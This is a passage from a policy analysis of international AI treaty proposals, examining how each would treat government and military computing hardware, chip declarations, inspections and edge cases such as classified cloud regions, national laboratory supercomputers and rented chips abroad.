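The online comment about MAGIC objects that the one permitted laboratory could make the same fatal mistake as any other. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest that the laboratory start by experimenting with models like GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's figures, twenty times the cap for everyone else.

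*Taking control* gives the laboratory the job of building safe systems, with no mandate to build powerful ones quickly. It would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. If it couldn't prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which it could do because the global cap would free it from competition. The site would have no internet connection, and staff would work in separate compartments after strict background checks.

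This is a good answer to the danger that comes from haste, because a monopoly would lose very little by pausing for a year, whereas a company might lose its market. It answers the rest of the objection less well, because the plan works only if researchers can tell whether a design is safe before they scale it up. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs so far. They also admit that some of the laboratory's discoveries would be dangerous. For example, a leaked method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest existing models much stronger. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member countries.

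Their confidence in secrecy rests partly on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The project employed about 130,000 people, yet the US military kept it secret from the public. It is an awkward precedent, though, because it failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Belfield notes that several Soviet spies had access to them, of whom Klaus Fuchs was perhaps the most important.

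The secrecy also makes trust difficult. A country would give up its own advanced program, including any military one, in return for a share in a laboratory whose research it might not be allowed to see. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that states would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety. A small country might well accept those terms, but the American and Chinese governments would want their own people inside, and each would worry that the other's people were passing research to their own government.

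### Why a monopoly might need fewer inspections

The political scientists Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager make a different argument for a single international developer, based on how closely states would have to monitor one another.

If a treaty caps training runs but leaves the chips with states and firms, inspectors have to find out how each owner uses them and distinguish allowed runs from forbidden ones, possibly inside military data centers. An international monopoly would instead control the chips themselves, which every developer needs. If no state has enough chips to build a dangerous system, inspectors don't need to know how states use the chips they still have.

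The idea dates from 1946, when the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, concluded that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security", partly because inspectors would have to separate acceptable nuclear work from unacceptable work. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines. The equivalent for AI would be control of the supply chain for advanced chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a monopoly might eventually become self-enforcing, because if the leading states pooled their resources, the joint project could get so far ahead that nobody else would see any point in competing.

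Under a monopoly, a defense ministry would not have to open its training runs to inspectors. But other states would still need to know how many chips it had, so it would have to declare them and perhaps hand most of them over. It might prefer inspections to losing its chips. The paper also predicts that a monopoly would require chip tracking.

Making inspections less intrusive also depends on controlling hardware, and MAGIC as proposed would mostly control training runs. Its members would keep their data centers and promise not to exceed the threshold, so someone would still have to check how they used those data centers. MAGIC would need inspections about as intrusive as those for a compute cap unless members also limited the number of chips each could hold.

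Emery-Xu and colleagues list other weaknesses themselves. Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed, so the allowance would have to shrink. If even modest systems could help someone make biological weapons, the world would need broad verification anyway. A state or group of states might capture the monopoly and shut the others out, which is a particular worry for poorer countries. As safeguards, they suggest that the hardware could require digital keys from several governments before a large run starts, or that the laboratory could be located where any major power could destroy it.

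### Have great powers ever accepted such limits?

In the same paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which great powers agreed not to develop an important military technology unless they had another to replace it. Any plan to inspect American and Chinese military computing has to address this finding. They consider the IAEA a model that applies "largely to regional powers", since its intrusive inspections fall on states without nuclear weapons.

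They explain away the apparent exceptions. The great powers gave up biological weapons in 1972, but they had more useful nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned deploying nuclear weapons in space, where they offered little military advantage, and left states free to develop them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses that didn't work well at the time, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

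The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to count against the paper's argument, since it made the United States and Russia admit inspectors and destroy what they had declared. The paper's appendix describes it as an "intrusive verification regime". A possible reply is that chemical weapons, like biological ones, had substitutes. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is harder to explain this way, because battleships were the strongest weapons of their day and nothing had clearly replaced them. But that treaty limited the number and size of ships more than it limited new technology. It had no inspections, and Japan left it at the end of 1936.

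The claim is strongest when limited to the development of something new and irreplaceable. It is less useful for judging whether great powers would ever let foreigners count their military equipment. The appendix lists only national technical means for New START, but that treaty also let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. The two governments accepted these inspections when each already had so many warheads that one more made little difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to know whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If it doesn't, a single violation might give the cheater a decisive lead, and inspectors would have to detect a breakout (an attempt to build the prohibited system before others can stop it) while there was still time to act.

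They also argue that AI is harder to count than bombs when it overlaps with cyberweapons, which work only as long as the target doesn't know about them. In their words, "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". This is a good reason not to make an army list its hacking tools or describe its models, but a much weaker reason to hide how many chips are in a building, because a rival couldn't learn from that number which flaws the army has found in its software.

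An international monopoly has no precedent either. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. The paper doesn't claim to know which approach would work best for AI, but it describes an arrangement like the NPT as the most feasible. A few leading powers would keep advanced AI, deny it to others and agree on rules for its use. Those powers might need to disclose only modest things to each other, such as their military doctrines, while other states accepted limits on their chips. The paper warns that this would not be enough if the danger came from competition among the leading powers. In that case, the governments required to disclose the least would be running the riskiest projects.

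## Proposals that cover only private developers, by exclusion or by silence

Some researchers would start with companies and leave the dispute over military inspections for later. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explicitly excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommended in 2025 and Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" both place their reporting duties on companies. Both would also apply their safety rules to government systems, but neither clearly requires a ministry to declare its chips.

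### What counts as civilian AI

Under Trager and colleagues' definition, AI is non-civilian, and so exempt from the rules, only if it is built "under the direct authority of the state" and for a sensitive purpose, such as defense or espionage. If a health ministry trains a model to read hospital scans, it acts under state authority, but the purpose is probably not sensitive, so the model is civilian. A company's chatbot is also civilian, even if an army later buys access to it.

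However, they write in their introduction that the distinction depends on "the application context of the technology", a different test that changes some of the answers.

| System | Judged by who built it and why | Judged by how people use it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's general model, used by the public | Civilian | Civilian |
| The same model, used by an army to plan operations | Civilian | Military |
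| A health ministry's model for reading scans | Civilian | Civilian |
| A defense ministry's planning model | Military | Military |
| A defense ministry's model, later given to hospitals | Military | Civilian |

The first test suits their plan better, because a regulator has to decide on a license before training starts, when nobody knows every use the model will have. Neither test works well for chips, because the same cluster can train a public chatbot in March and an intelligence model in April. Classifying hardware by its current use would let a government exempt a data center whenever sensitive work began.

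### Certifying states instead of firms

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would work like this:

1. The IAIO sets minimum safety standards, with advice from national regulators, companies and researchers.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and regulates the firms on its territory.
3. The IAIO checks whether the state has passed the laws and is able to enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
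4. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to export chips to those states.

The paper suggests three kinds of license as one possible set of standards. A firm would need one license to train or release a model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and another to operate as a large AI developer. Data centers with more than about 1,000 chips would need a third license. Their operators would have to account for every data-center chip they bought from manufacturers and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

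The defense ministry in the earlier examples has 2,000 H100s, twice that number. It would still not need a license for a military model, because the whole system excludes such models.

The design borrows from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If US regulators find that a country falls short of ICAO standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States. The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering, and Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012.

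They suggest making adoption of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each government hopes another will do it. Under this rule, a certified state's law would already include the restrictions, and the state would have to act to avoid applying them. They acknowledge that if a few large markets left, others could follow.

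Trade pressure works on countries that want to sell AI products. An army doesn't export its planning model, so it loses nothing if other countries refuse to import it. A ban on chip exports could hurt an army that depends on foreign chips, but it would do little harm to the American army.

Aviation and shipping law also leave out the military, though not always completely. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, applies only to civil aircraft. For military, customs and police aircraft, governments agree to have "due regard" for the safety of civil ones. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, exempts warships but requires each state to ensure they follow the rules as far as is reasonable and practicable, without impairing their operations. Trager and colleagues don't propose a similar clause for AI, which would commit an army to follow the civilian safety rules where it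 could, although outsiders couldn't check whether it did.

The IAIO would learn little about American or Chinese data centers of any kind, because national regulators would deal with the firms. This is intentional, since inspectors who examine how a company trains its best models could carry its methods to a rival. Smaller states could ask the IAIO to monitor firms for them, partly for credibility. The paper quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's work to elevator inspections and remarked that a sign saying the owner had done the inspection might be less convincing. A government that vouches for its own army's computers has the same credibility problem, and the IAIO would not help with it.

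### Would the chip registry list armies?

Trager and colleagues mention tracking chips in three places, and the scope differs each time. They recommend exploring a registry of who owns specialized AI hardware, with a unique identifier for each piece, and don't limit it to any type of owner. They list tracking the location and ownership of "key inputs to civilian AI" as a possible function of the IAIO. In a footnote to their conclusion, they support tracking "all AI-specialized computing hardware", but call this slightly outside the paper's scope.

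The footnote would cover an army's chips. The passage on the IAIO might not, although they add that the information could help later efforts to regulate non-civilian AI, and a list without military chips would be of limited use for that. They probably want state owners on the registry eventually, but they treat tracking as optional and never propose requiring governments to report what they own.

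A registry that left out armies would also be hard to run. Suppose a cloud company registers 2,000 chips and then sells them to a defense ministry. The registry must either list the ministry as the new owner or record that 2,000 chips have left the civilian list. Other states with access to the records would learn the number in both cases, but they would learn where the chips went only in the first. To hide even the number, the ministry would have to buy through a front company or directly from a manufacturer that didn't report military sales. Drafters who wanted to protect military secrets could have the registry list the state as owner and leave out the agency and address.

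### Do the reasons for starting with civilian AI still hold?

Trager and colleagues argue for putting civilian AI first because firms lead development, states can regulate firms now, and arms control is slow. They also call regulating military AI urgent and want states to pursue it in parallel. They write that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, that states can compete more ruthlessly than companies, and that the states furthest behind may have the strongest reasons to cut corners. As an example of the risks governments take, they cite the first nuclear test, which went ahead although Manhattan Project scientists thought there was a small chance it would ignite the atmosphere.

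#### Firms lead development

The paper estimates that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, while American firms invested about $47 billion, nearly 16 times as much. It also reports that industry produced the overwhelming majority of that year's cutting-edge models. These figures are now out of date, and they were always incomplete as a basis for an international rule, because for China the paper gives private investment of $13.4 billion but no government figure.

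Later data on hardware point the same way. In 2025, Epoch AI published a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies' share of the total computing power in it had grown from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and secret military clusters would be the most likely to be missing. Epoch AI's later chip count, mentioned above, traced most chips to companies. The count can't rule out that governments own much of the remainder, but nobody has shown that they do.

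Public computing power can also grow while its share falls. If the world's total grew tenfold while the public share fell from 60 to 20 percent, public computing power would more than triple. The US government has kept buying. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

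Whether the premise supports the exclusion depends on which models are dangerous. If the danger comes from the world's most advanced model, regulators should watch whoever is building it, which is still most likely a company. But if any model above a fixed threshold is dangerous, market share hardly matters. The ministry with 2,000 H100s owns a tiny fraction of the world's chips but could cross Trager and colleagues' suggested threshold within a week.

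Armed forces now also use the companies' models. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In an opinion piece for Persuasion (2026), Miotti quoted General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The quotation suggests that the most capable system for attacking military networks came from a private company, but Miotti campaigns for strict limits on AI, and one quotation is weak evidence of how armies use such models.

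This partly supports Trager and colleagues, since licensing the company would cover the training of a model that the army then uses. It also makes their boundary between civilian and military AI harder to draw. If an army runs a company's model on the army's own chips, the model is civilian by one of their tests and military by the other, and the status of the chips is unclear.

#### States can regulate firms now

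Governments have more power over private developers than many people expected in 2023. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. In June, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, federal officials in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month because of the US government.

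More permanent rules were also under discussion. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzed a blueprint for federal regulation that OpenAI published on June 2, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill.

These actions were all national, and the international half of the premise has held up less well. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit in late 2023 would start the process and that states could agree on the structure within six months. They cited the Chicago Convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month. The summit took place in Britain that November, but three years later states have not created anything like the IAIO.

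States have concluded one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no limits on training or chips. The convention gives some support to the idea that governments can agree once they set the military aside, because it excludes national defense. But it applies first to public authorities and gives each Party some choice in how to deal with private firms. It therefore binds governments while protecting defense secrets. Trager and colleagues' division between civilian and military AI would also allow this.

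#### Arms control is slow

Military arms control can take years to negotiate. The talks that produced START I began in 1982 and ended in 1991. Yet some of the few joint statements the United States and China have made on AI concern military use: the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026. Governments may find it easier to agree on how an army makes decisions than on what a profitable company may build. But neither statement came with inspections, and verification usually takes the most time to negotiate.

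Verifying limits on "military AI" also involves two different tasks. Checking the software inside a drone or a missile could remain impossible for many years. Counting the chips in an army data center needs little more than inspectors and cameras, although an army might still refuse to let them in. In their later work on verification, Harack and Trager were much more hopeful about data centers than about AI-enabled weapons. The slowness of arms control is therefore a good reason to postpone a treaty on AI weapons, but a weaker reason to postpone declarations of government chips.

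#### Would civilian rules lead to military ones?

Trager and colleagues expect civilian regulation to be "an important first step" towards rules for states and their armed forces. They say most military technology relies on civilian products and supply chains, so safer civilian AI would make military AI somewhat safer too. People could also come to expect armies to meet civilian standards. Officials would gain experience with monitoring methods that they could later adapt for military sites.

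The supply-chain argument is convincing for hardware. If regulators required every new AI chip to have secure monitoring features, armies that bought standard chips would get those features too, and a later treaty could use them. An army could order chips without the features, but it would need a willing manufacturer.

Experience from past cooperation between countries may carry over too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for lessons in that experience. Two of Trager's co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, worked on it with American and Chinese researchers, among others. The paper argues that verification can give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its safety commitments. That applies whether the commitments concern companies or the state itself.

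The legal precedents are less encouraging. The Chicago Convention still excludes military aircraft more than 80 years after governments signed it, and nuclear safeguards have not spread to the weapons programs of the five recognized nuclear powers. Civilian rules can last for decades without extending to the military, particularly if the exclusion is what persuaded armies to accept them. A treaty could set a date for negotiating on government-owned compute, but Trager and colleagues don't include one, and the compute-cap treaty sets no dates for any of its promised protocols.

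### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten ended their review of international proposals by recommending a treaty of their own, which they outlined as a list of provisions without drafting articles. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a training threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would evaluate each model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure that development paused. Existential Risk Observatory's post announcing the work, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, also describes a pause that depends on what the institutes find.

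Most of the remaining provisions are suited to companies. Accredited private auditors would check developers' security and management. Cloud providers would identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. These duties alone might suggest that the treaty ignores governments.

Scholefield and colleagues write that their treaty "would ideally apply" to models that companies or public bodies develop for civilian or military purposes. This is about as broad as the military wording in the compute-cap treaty. They also reject the kind of exemption for an international laboratory that MAGIC would have. But "ideally" weakens the statement. It could mean that negotiators may drop military models if they have to, or only that the whole proposal is an aspiration.

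If the defense ministry trained a model above the threshold, it would be a developer under this wording, and the national institute, which belongs to the same government, would have to evaluate the model. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive evaluations only on models from their own country, so other states would have to accept the results. China might trust a British institute to be honest about a British company, since the institute gains little by protecting it, but would have less reason to trust the institute's evaluation of a British military model.

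The reporting duty for cloud providers wouldn't reveal chips that a ministry owns itself, because the ministry has no provider to report on it. The treaty includes other ways to find those chips, such as customs records, remote monitoring and a requirement to report sales and purchases of AI hardware. If that requirement included sales to governments, Nvidia would have to report the ministry's order, and the ministry might have to report it too. Other states could then learn about the chips when they were sold, but no provision requires a government to report regularly on which chips it owns or where it keeps them.

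The provisions also include routine and challenge inspections, possibly by an international institution, to reduce suspicion between states. If the treaty covered military models, inspectors would presumably need access to military sites, but the provisions don't specify whether they would have it or what happens if a government refuses.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a framework led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with poorer countries, and stopping nonmembers, mainly through chip export controls, from undermining those efforts.

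The safety commitment covers "any frontier AI systems developed or deployed within their jurisdiction". Like the clause in the MIRI agreement, it applies by jurisdiction, but to AI systems instead of chips. If the Pentagon trained an advanced model in Virginia, the model would have to meet the common standards. Because the commitment includes systems that are "deployed", it also covers a model that an army runs but a company developed, which a duty on developers would not. Countries would still decide for themselves how to handle systems without dangerous capabilities.

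To enforce the standards, members would monitor large computing providers and the companies that use the most cloud computing. An army with its own data center is neither, so it would not be monitored. Like the conditional treaty, the framework applies its safety rule to ministries but does not monitor whether they comply.

O'Keefe recognizes part of this problem. He writes that the plan "probably works best if most frontier AI development is done by private actors", and if other members can trust each state to regulate those actors in good faith. He warns that national security concerns may lead governments to commission advanced systems, modify them or build their own, and that asking a state to regulate its own development "may be harder" than asking it to regulate companies. Governments might also be lenient with leading companies they consider important for security. He lists these points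 among the open questions, so his emphasis on companies does not mean he decided to exempt governments.

The framework does include checks on states. Experts from a central organization could inspect or evaluate how well a member applied the standards, members could assess one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services. A state that failed could face expulsion and lose access to advanced chips and models. The United States and its allies would control that access, so the threat would most restrain members that depend on them. An ally that suspected an American military laboratory of breaking the rules might be unable to cut off its chips.

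O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, but he expects that if China built its own chip industry, the framework would be much weaker without China. If China joined, the other members would presumably want to know about the Chinese army's data centers, and China would want to know about theirs. The framework would then need rules on government-owned compute, which the allies who started it might have been content to do without.

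In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. (This is Craig Martin, not the Samuel Martin who worked on the conditional treaty.) Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If each country holds back only because the other does, each seems to need some assurance about the other's military, since a government that stopped its companies while its military carried on would not have shown much restraint. This is an inference from the logic of mutual restraint, and it doesn't determine whether a government should declare its chips or prove its restraint in some other way.

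### Is a ministry a "developer"?

The table shows what the three proposals with specific duties would mean for a defense ministry that trains a model on its own chips.

| Proposal | Operative wording | Do the safety rules cover the ministry's model? | Must the ministry declare its chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | "Firms would be required to submit information" | No, if the model has a military or intelligence purpose | Not under the licenses; unclear under the optional registry |
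| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits for "developers of models above the threshold" | Yes, "ideally" | No, though it might have to report purchases |
| O'Keefe | Systems "developed or deployed within their jurisdiction" | Yes | No |

In ordinary English, a ministry that trains a model is its developer. A duty on "developers" should therefore bind the ministry unless the context suggests otherwise, while a duty on "firms" or "companies" would not. A duty on "cloud providers" would bind a ministry only if it supplied computing power to others. Running a shared data center for several agencies might count, although a lawyer could object that agencies of the same government aren't customers.

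Articles on licenses and fines often suggest that the drafters had businesses in mind, which supports reading a treaty as covering only private developers. Scholefield and colleagues' sentence about military use would counter that argument if it stayed in the final text.

A second problem arises when a state turns the treaty into national law. Courts in some countries presume that a statute doesn't bind the government unless the legislature clearly meant it to. In 2017, the UK Supreme Court ruled that England's ban on smoking in enclosed public places didn't bind the Crown, so a prisoner couldn't enforce it in a state-run prison. In 2019, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could use certain procedures to challenge a patent. A British or American law that required "any person developing an advanced model" to report it might leave out the army for the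 same reason, even if the legislature had never considered the question.

Under the Vienna Convention, a state can't use its national law to excuse breaking a treaty. Other Parties could complain if a state's army failed to report, but only if the treaty clearly required it to. If the treaty only required each Party to "require developers to report", the government could answer that it had complied by passing such a law. Drafters can prevent this by adding "including its own ministries, armed forces and intelligence services" after "developers", and by requiring the state to report for those bodies directly. Drafters who want to exempt governments should say so in the text, so that other states know what they are signing.

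## Hard cases: contractors, national laboratories, rented chips and bases abroad

Most of the wording examined so far is easiest to apply when a ministry owns its chips, keeps them in its own country and uses them for one kind of work. But governments also buy computing from companies, hire contractors to run laboratories, rent chips in other countries and keep hardware on foreign bases. The treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the MIRI agreement and the civilian AI plan by Trager and colleagues differ in how they treat these arrangements. They cover few of them directly, so many of the answers given here are interpretations.

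### Ownership, control, location, purpose and size

A treaty can connect chips to a government by their ownership, control, location, purpose and quantity. These criteria all point to the same state for an army data center at home, but they may not for a system like Australia's Top Secret Cloud. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence* describes a plan for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, to build the system for the country's defense and intelligence agencies. The government will spend at least A$2 billion on it over ten years. Giannini reported in *Top secret 'cloud' service to bolster Australian spies* that the system would have no connection to the internet and should be running by mid-2027.

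The data centers are in Australia and serve Australian purposes. AWS is an American company, so a test based on ownership might assign them to the United States. Control is probably shared, since the agencies decide what to run and the company keeps the machines working. The announced figures give the spending but not the number of chips, so outsiders can't tell whether the data centers would meet a size threshold.

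| Test | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Sales records can show it | A government can rent instead of buying |
| Control | It identifies who could start a forbidden training run | Secret contracts can hide it |
| Location | Inspectors can check it | The host country may know nothing about the chips |
| Purpose | It lets a treaty leave out sensitive work | It can change overnight, and often only the user knows it |
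| Size | Inspectors can count chips | A government can split up its holdings |

The compute-cap treaty's reporting article uses size as its only criterion and doesn't define "large". The MIRI agreement combines size with jurisdiction, which depends mostly on location and control. Trager and colleagues exclude AI based on control and purpose together, and use size to decide which data centers need a license. None of the three makes ownership decisive, which is sensible because a government that rents 10,000 chips can train the same models as one that buys them.

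The next table shows who would have to declare the chips in six cases, and the wording that determines this. An asterisk marks an interpretation. Declarations go to international authorities under the compute-cap treaty, to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) under the MIRI agreement, and only to a national regulator under the civilian AI plan.

| Chips | Compute-cap treaty | MIRI agreement | Civilian AI plan |
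|---|---|---|---|
| A US company's classified cloud, used by an intelligence service | The US*: "large concentrations" | The US: "within their jurisdiction" | The company*: "all data-center-quality chips" |
| A US national laboratory's supercomputer | The US*: "can be used to build" | The US: "every supercomputer" | Probably nobody*: "sensitive purposes" |
| A Chinese state-owned company's data center | China*: "large concentrations" | China: "within their jurisdiction" | The company: "Data Center Operators" |
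| Chips that a government rents abroad | The host country*: "locations" | The host country*: "within their jurisdiction" | The cloud company*: "all data-center-quality chips" |
| A military cluster on a base abroad | The army's own state*: "self-report" | The army's own state, and perhaps the host*: "within their jurisdiction" | Nobody: "the military" |
| Small, separate military systems | Nobody: "large concentrations" | Nobody, while they stay apart: "not aggregated or networked" | Nobody: "the military" |

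### A company's cloud for an intelligence service

AWS has run classified clouds for the US government for more than a decade. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) traces this business to a $600 million CIA contract in 2013, under which AWS supplied all 18 US intelligence agencies. Amazon followed with its Top Secret-East region in 2014 and later added Top Secret-West. (A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as one service.)

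Amazon announced a plan in November 2025 to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction starting in 2026, according to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* (2025). Agencies would get Nvidia chips, Amazon's own Trainium chips and software for training models. At the 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server used earlier, 1.3 gigawatts could power about a million H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. The Top Secret share isn't public, but even a ten-thousandth of the total could power about 100 H100s, six times the number the MIRI agreement lets a Party leave undeclared.

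Several agencies share the Top Secret regions. If only one used a region, the answers would be the same.

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States would have to declare the region, because Article V covers large clusters no matter who owns them. Secret work done there would affect only how inspectors check the site.

Whether the AWS region must be reported under the compute-cap treaty depends on what "self-report" means. If a state had to report only hardware it owns, the region would be exempt, but so would nearly every other large AI data center, because companies own most of them, and the treaty could hardly work. A better interpretation is that the state must file the report itself, without waiting for inspectors to find the chips, and must include companies' hardware.

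Trager and colleagues would require licensed data center operators to account for "all data-center-quality chips purchased from fabricators". AWS is an operator, and that phrase doesn't exempt chips it puts in a classified cloud region. The wording better supports counting those chips even if a US official objects that the whole plan concerns civilian AI, because the definition of civilian AI excludes certain AI systems and doesn't mention hardware. However, AWS would report the number only to the American regulator, which could keep it from other governments.

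Another license condition bars operators from providing computing power "for unlicensed projects". Intelligence projects fall outside the licensing system, so read literally, the condition would stop AWS from hosting any of them. Trager and colleagues surely didn't intend that. A national law would need an exception for intelligence work, and the officials drafting it might well extend the exception to the chip count.

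### A weapons laboratory's supercomputer

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dedicated its El Capitan supercomputer in January 2025. It has 44,544 AMD processors, each almost exactly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so it counts as about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The laboratory uses it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions. Before the machine moved to classified work in 2025, a team from Livermore, AMD and Columbia University also used it for AI, predicting protein structures to create training data for another model. Suppose the laboratory now trains some models on it as well.

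The MIRI agreement's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", so the United States would have to declare El Capitan even if nobody had ever trained an AI model on it.

The compute-cap treaty reaches nearly the same result. It defines advanced hardware by what chips "can be used to build", regardless of their current use, so chips that run weapons simulations still qualify. On any sensible interpretation, 44,000 H100-equivalents must be a "large" concentration. The remaining doubt is whether the reporting duty covers government hardware at all, and the stronger reading is that it does.

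Trager and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to this machine. A conventional simulation of a weapon isn't AI, so it is neither civilian nor military AI. If the laboratory trained a model to predict how warheads age, the plan would exclude that model because the state would be building it for a sensitive purpose. A protein model trained for medical research would be civilian, even if the same staff built it on the same chips.

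The use of a contractor also complicates the case, because the US government owns the laboratory but a company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, runs it. One could argue that the company needs a license because it is a "firm" and a data center operator. The counterargument is that a contractor running a weapons laboratory works under the state's direct authority. The counterargument would probably win, and regulators would leave the machine alone. But this is a guess about how officials would behave, and the definition doesn't exempt whole buildings.

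### A state-owned company's data center

In September 2025, Chinese state television showed a data center that China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, had built in the western city of Xining. It reportedly had about 23,000 Chinese-made AI chips with a combined speed of 3,579 petaflops, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the site has about as much computing power as 3,600 Nvidia H100 chips.

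Under the MIRI agreement, China would have to declare the site whether or not the state owns the company. The site is in China and has more than 200 times the capacity that could go undeclared.

China would probably have to report the site under the compute-cap treaty too, but the treaty doesn't define "large" or specify a unit for measuring it. Chinese officials would have to report the site, which has 23,000 chips, if they set the threshold at 5,000 chips, but could leave it out if they set the threshold at 5,000 H100-equivalents.

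Trager and colleagues' definition doesn't exempt a company just because the state owns it, so China Unicom would need a license like any other operator with more than about 1,000 chips. It would report to a regulator belonging to the government that owns it.

The answer could change if the Chinese army asked China Unicom to train a model. The government chooses the company's top managers, so it could easily claim that the work was under its direct authority. The US government would have to argue that a contract with Amazon for similar work amounts to direct authority. The same definition might therefore exempt more data centers in China than in the United States, simply because the Chinese state owns more companies.

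### When one cluster serves both civilians and the military

AWS offers its Secret Cloud to intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, civilian agencies and defense companies. In July 2026 it began letting companies with security clearance use the service for their own classified work. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) lists isolation from commercial projects among the standards AWS meets for government clients. That isolation, however, doesn't separate the government's civilian work from its military work.

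A treaty that exempts military work therefore needs a rule for shared hardware, which Trager and colleagues don't provide. Take a data center with 2,000 chips, of which civilians use 1,200 and the army 800:

- **Count every chip if any of the work is civilian.** The operator declares all 2,000, so the exemption no longer hides the army's share.
- **Count no chips if any of the work is military.** A government could exempt any data center by giving the army one server.
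- **Count only the civilian share.** The operator declares 1,200 chips. If the army takes over another 300, the civilian share falls to 900, below the suggested licensing line of about 1,000, and the data center no longer needs a license.

Only the rule that counts every chip is hard to abuse, and it is the one that armies would like least.

Classifying a machine by its main purpose doesn't help much, because a large machine can do something dangerous in very little time. Under MIRI's assumptions about speed, El Capitan could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over six hours. If Livermore used it for weapons simulations 99 percent of the year, the remaining 1 percent would be enough for 13 training runs of that size. Knowing that El Capitan mainly runs weapons simulations would therefore barely help other governments judge whether it had been used to exceed a training limit.

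### Chips rented in another country

Suppose the French defense ministry rents 500 H100s from an American cloud company with a data center in Norway. France controls what the chips do, the company owns them, and they are located in Norway.

Under the MIRI agreement, Norway is the obvious state to declare the chips, because a state has jurisdiction over its own territory and Appendix D requires each country to find the clusters "within its borders". But states also claim jurisdiction over their companies' conduct abroad, so the United States might be responsible too. If both countries listed the chips, the serial numbers would show that they were the same 500. The greater risk is that neither country declares them because each expects the other to do so.

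France wouldn't have to put the chips on its register, but it couldn't use them to avoid the training limits. Article IV's reporting duty applies to runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", so France would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP. Norway arguably would too, because the data center carrying out the run is in its jurisdiction.

In discussing research, Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that employs someone in another who operates chips in a third. They worded the research ban to make each of those states responsible for its part. Article V has no similar wording for chips.

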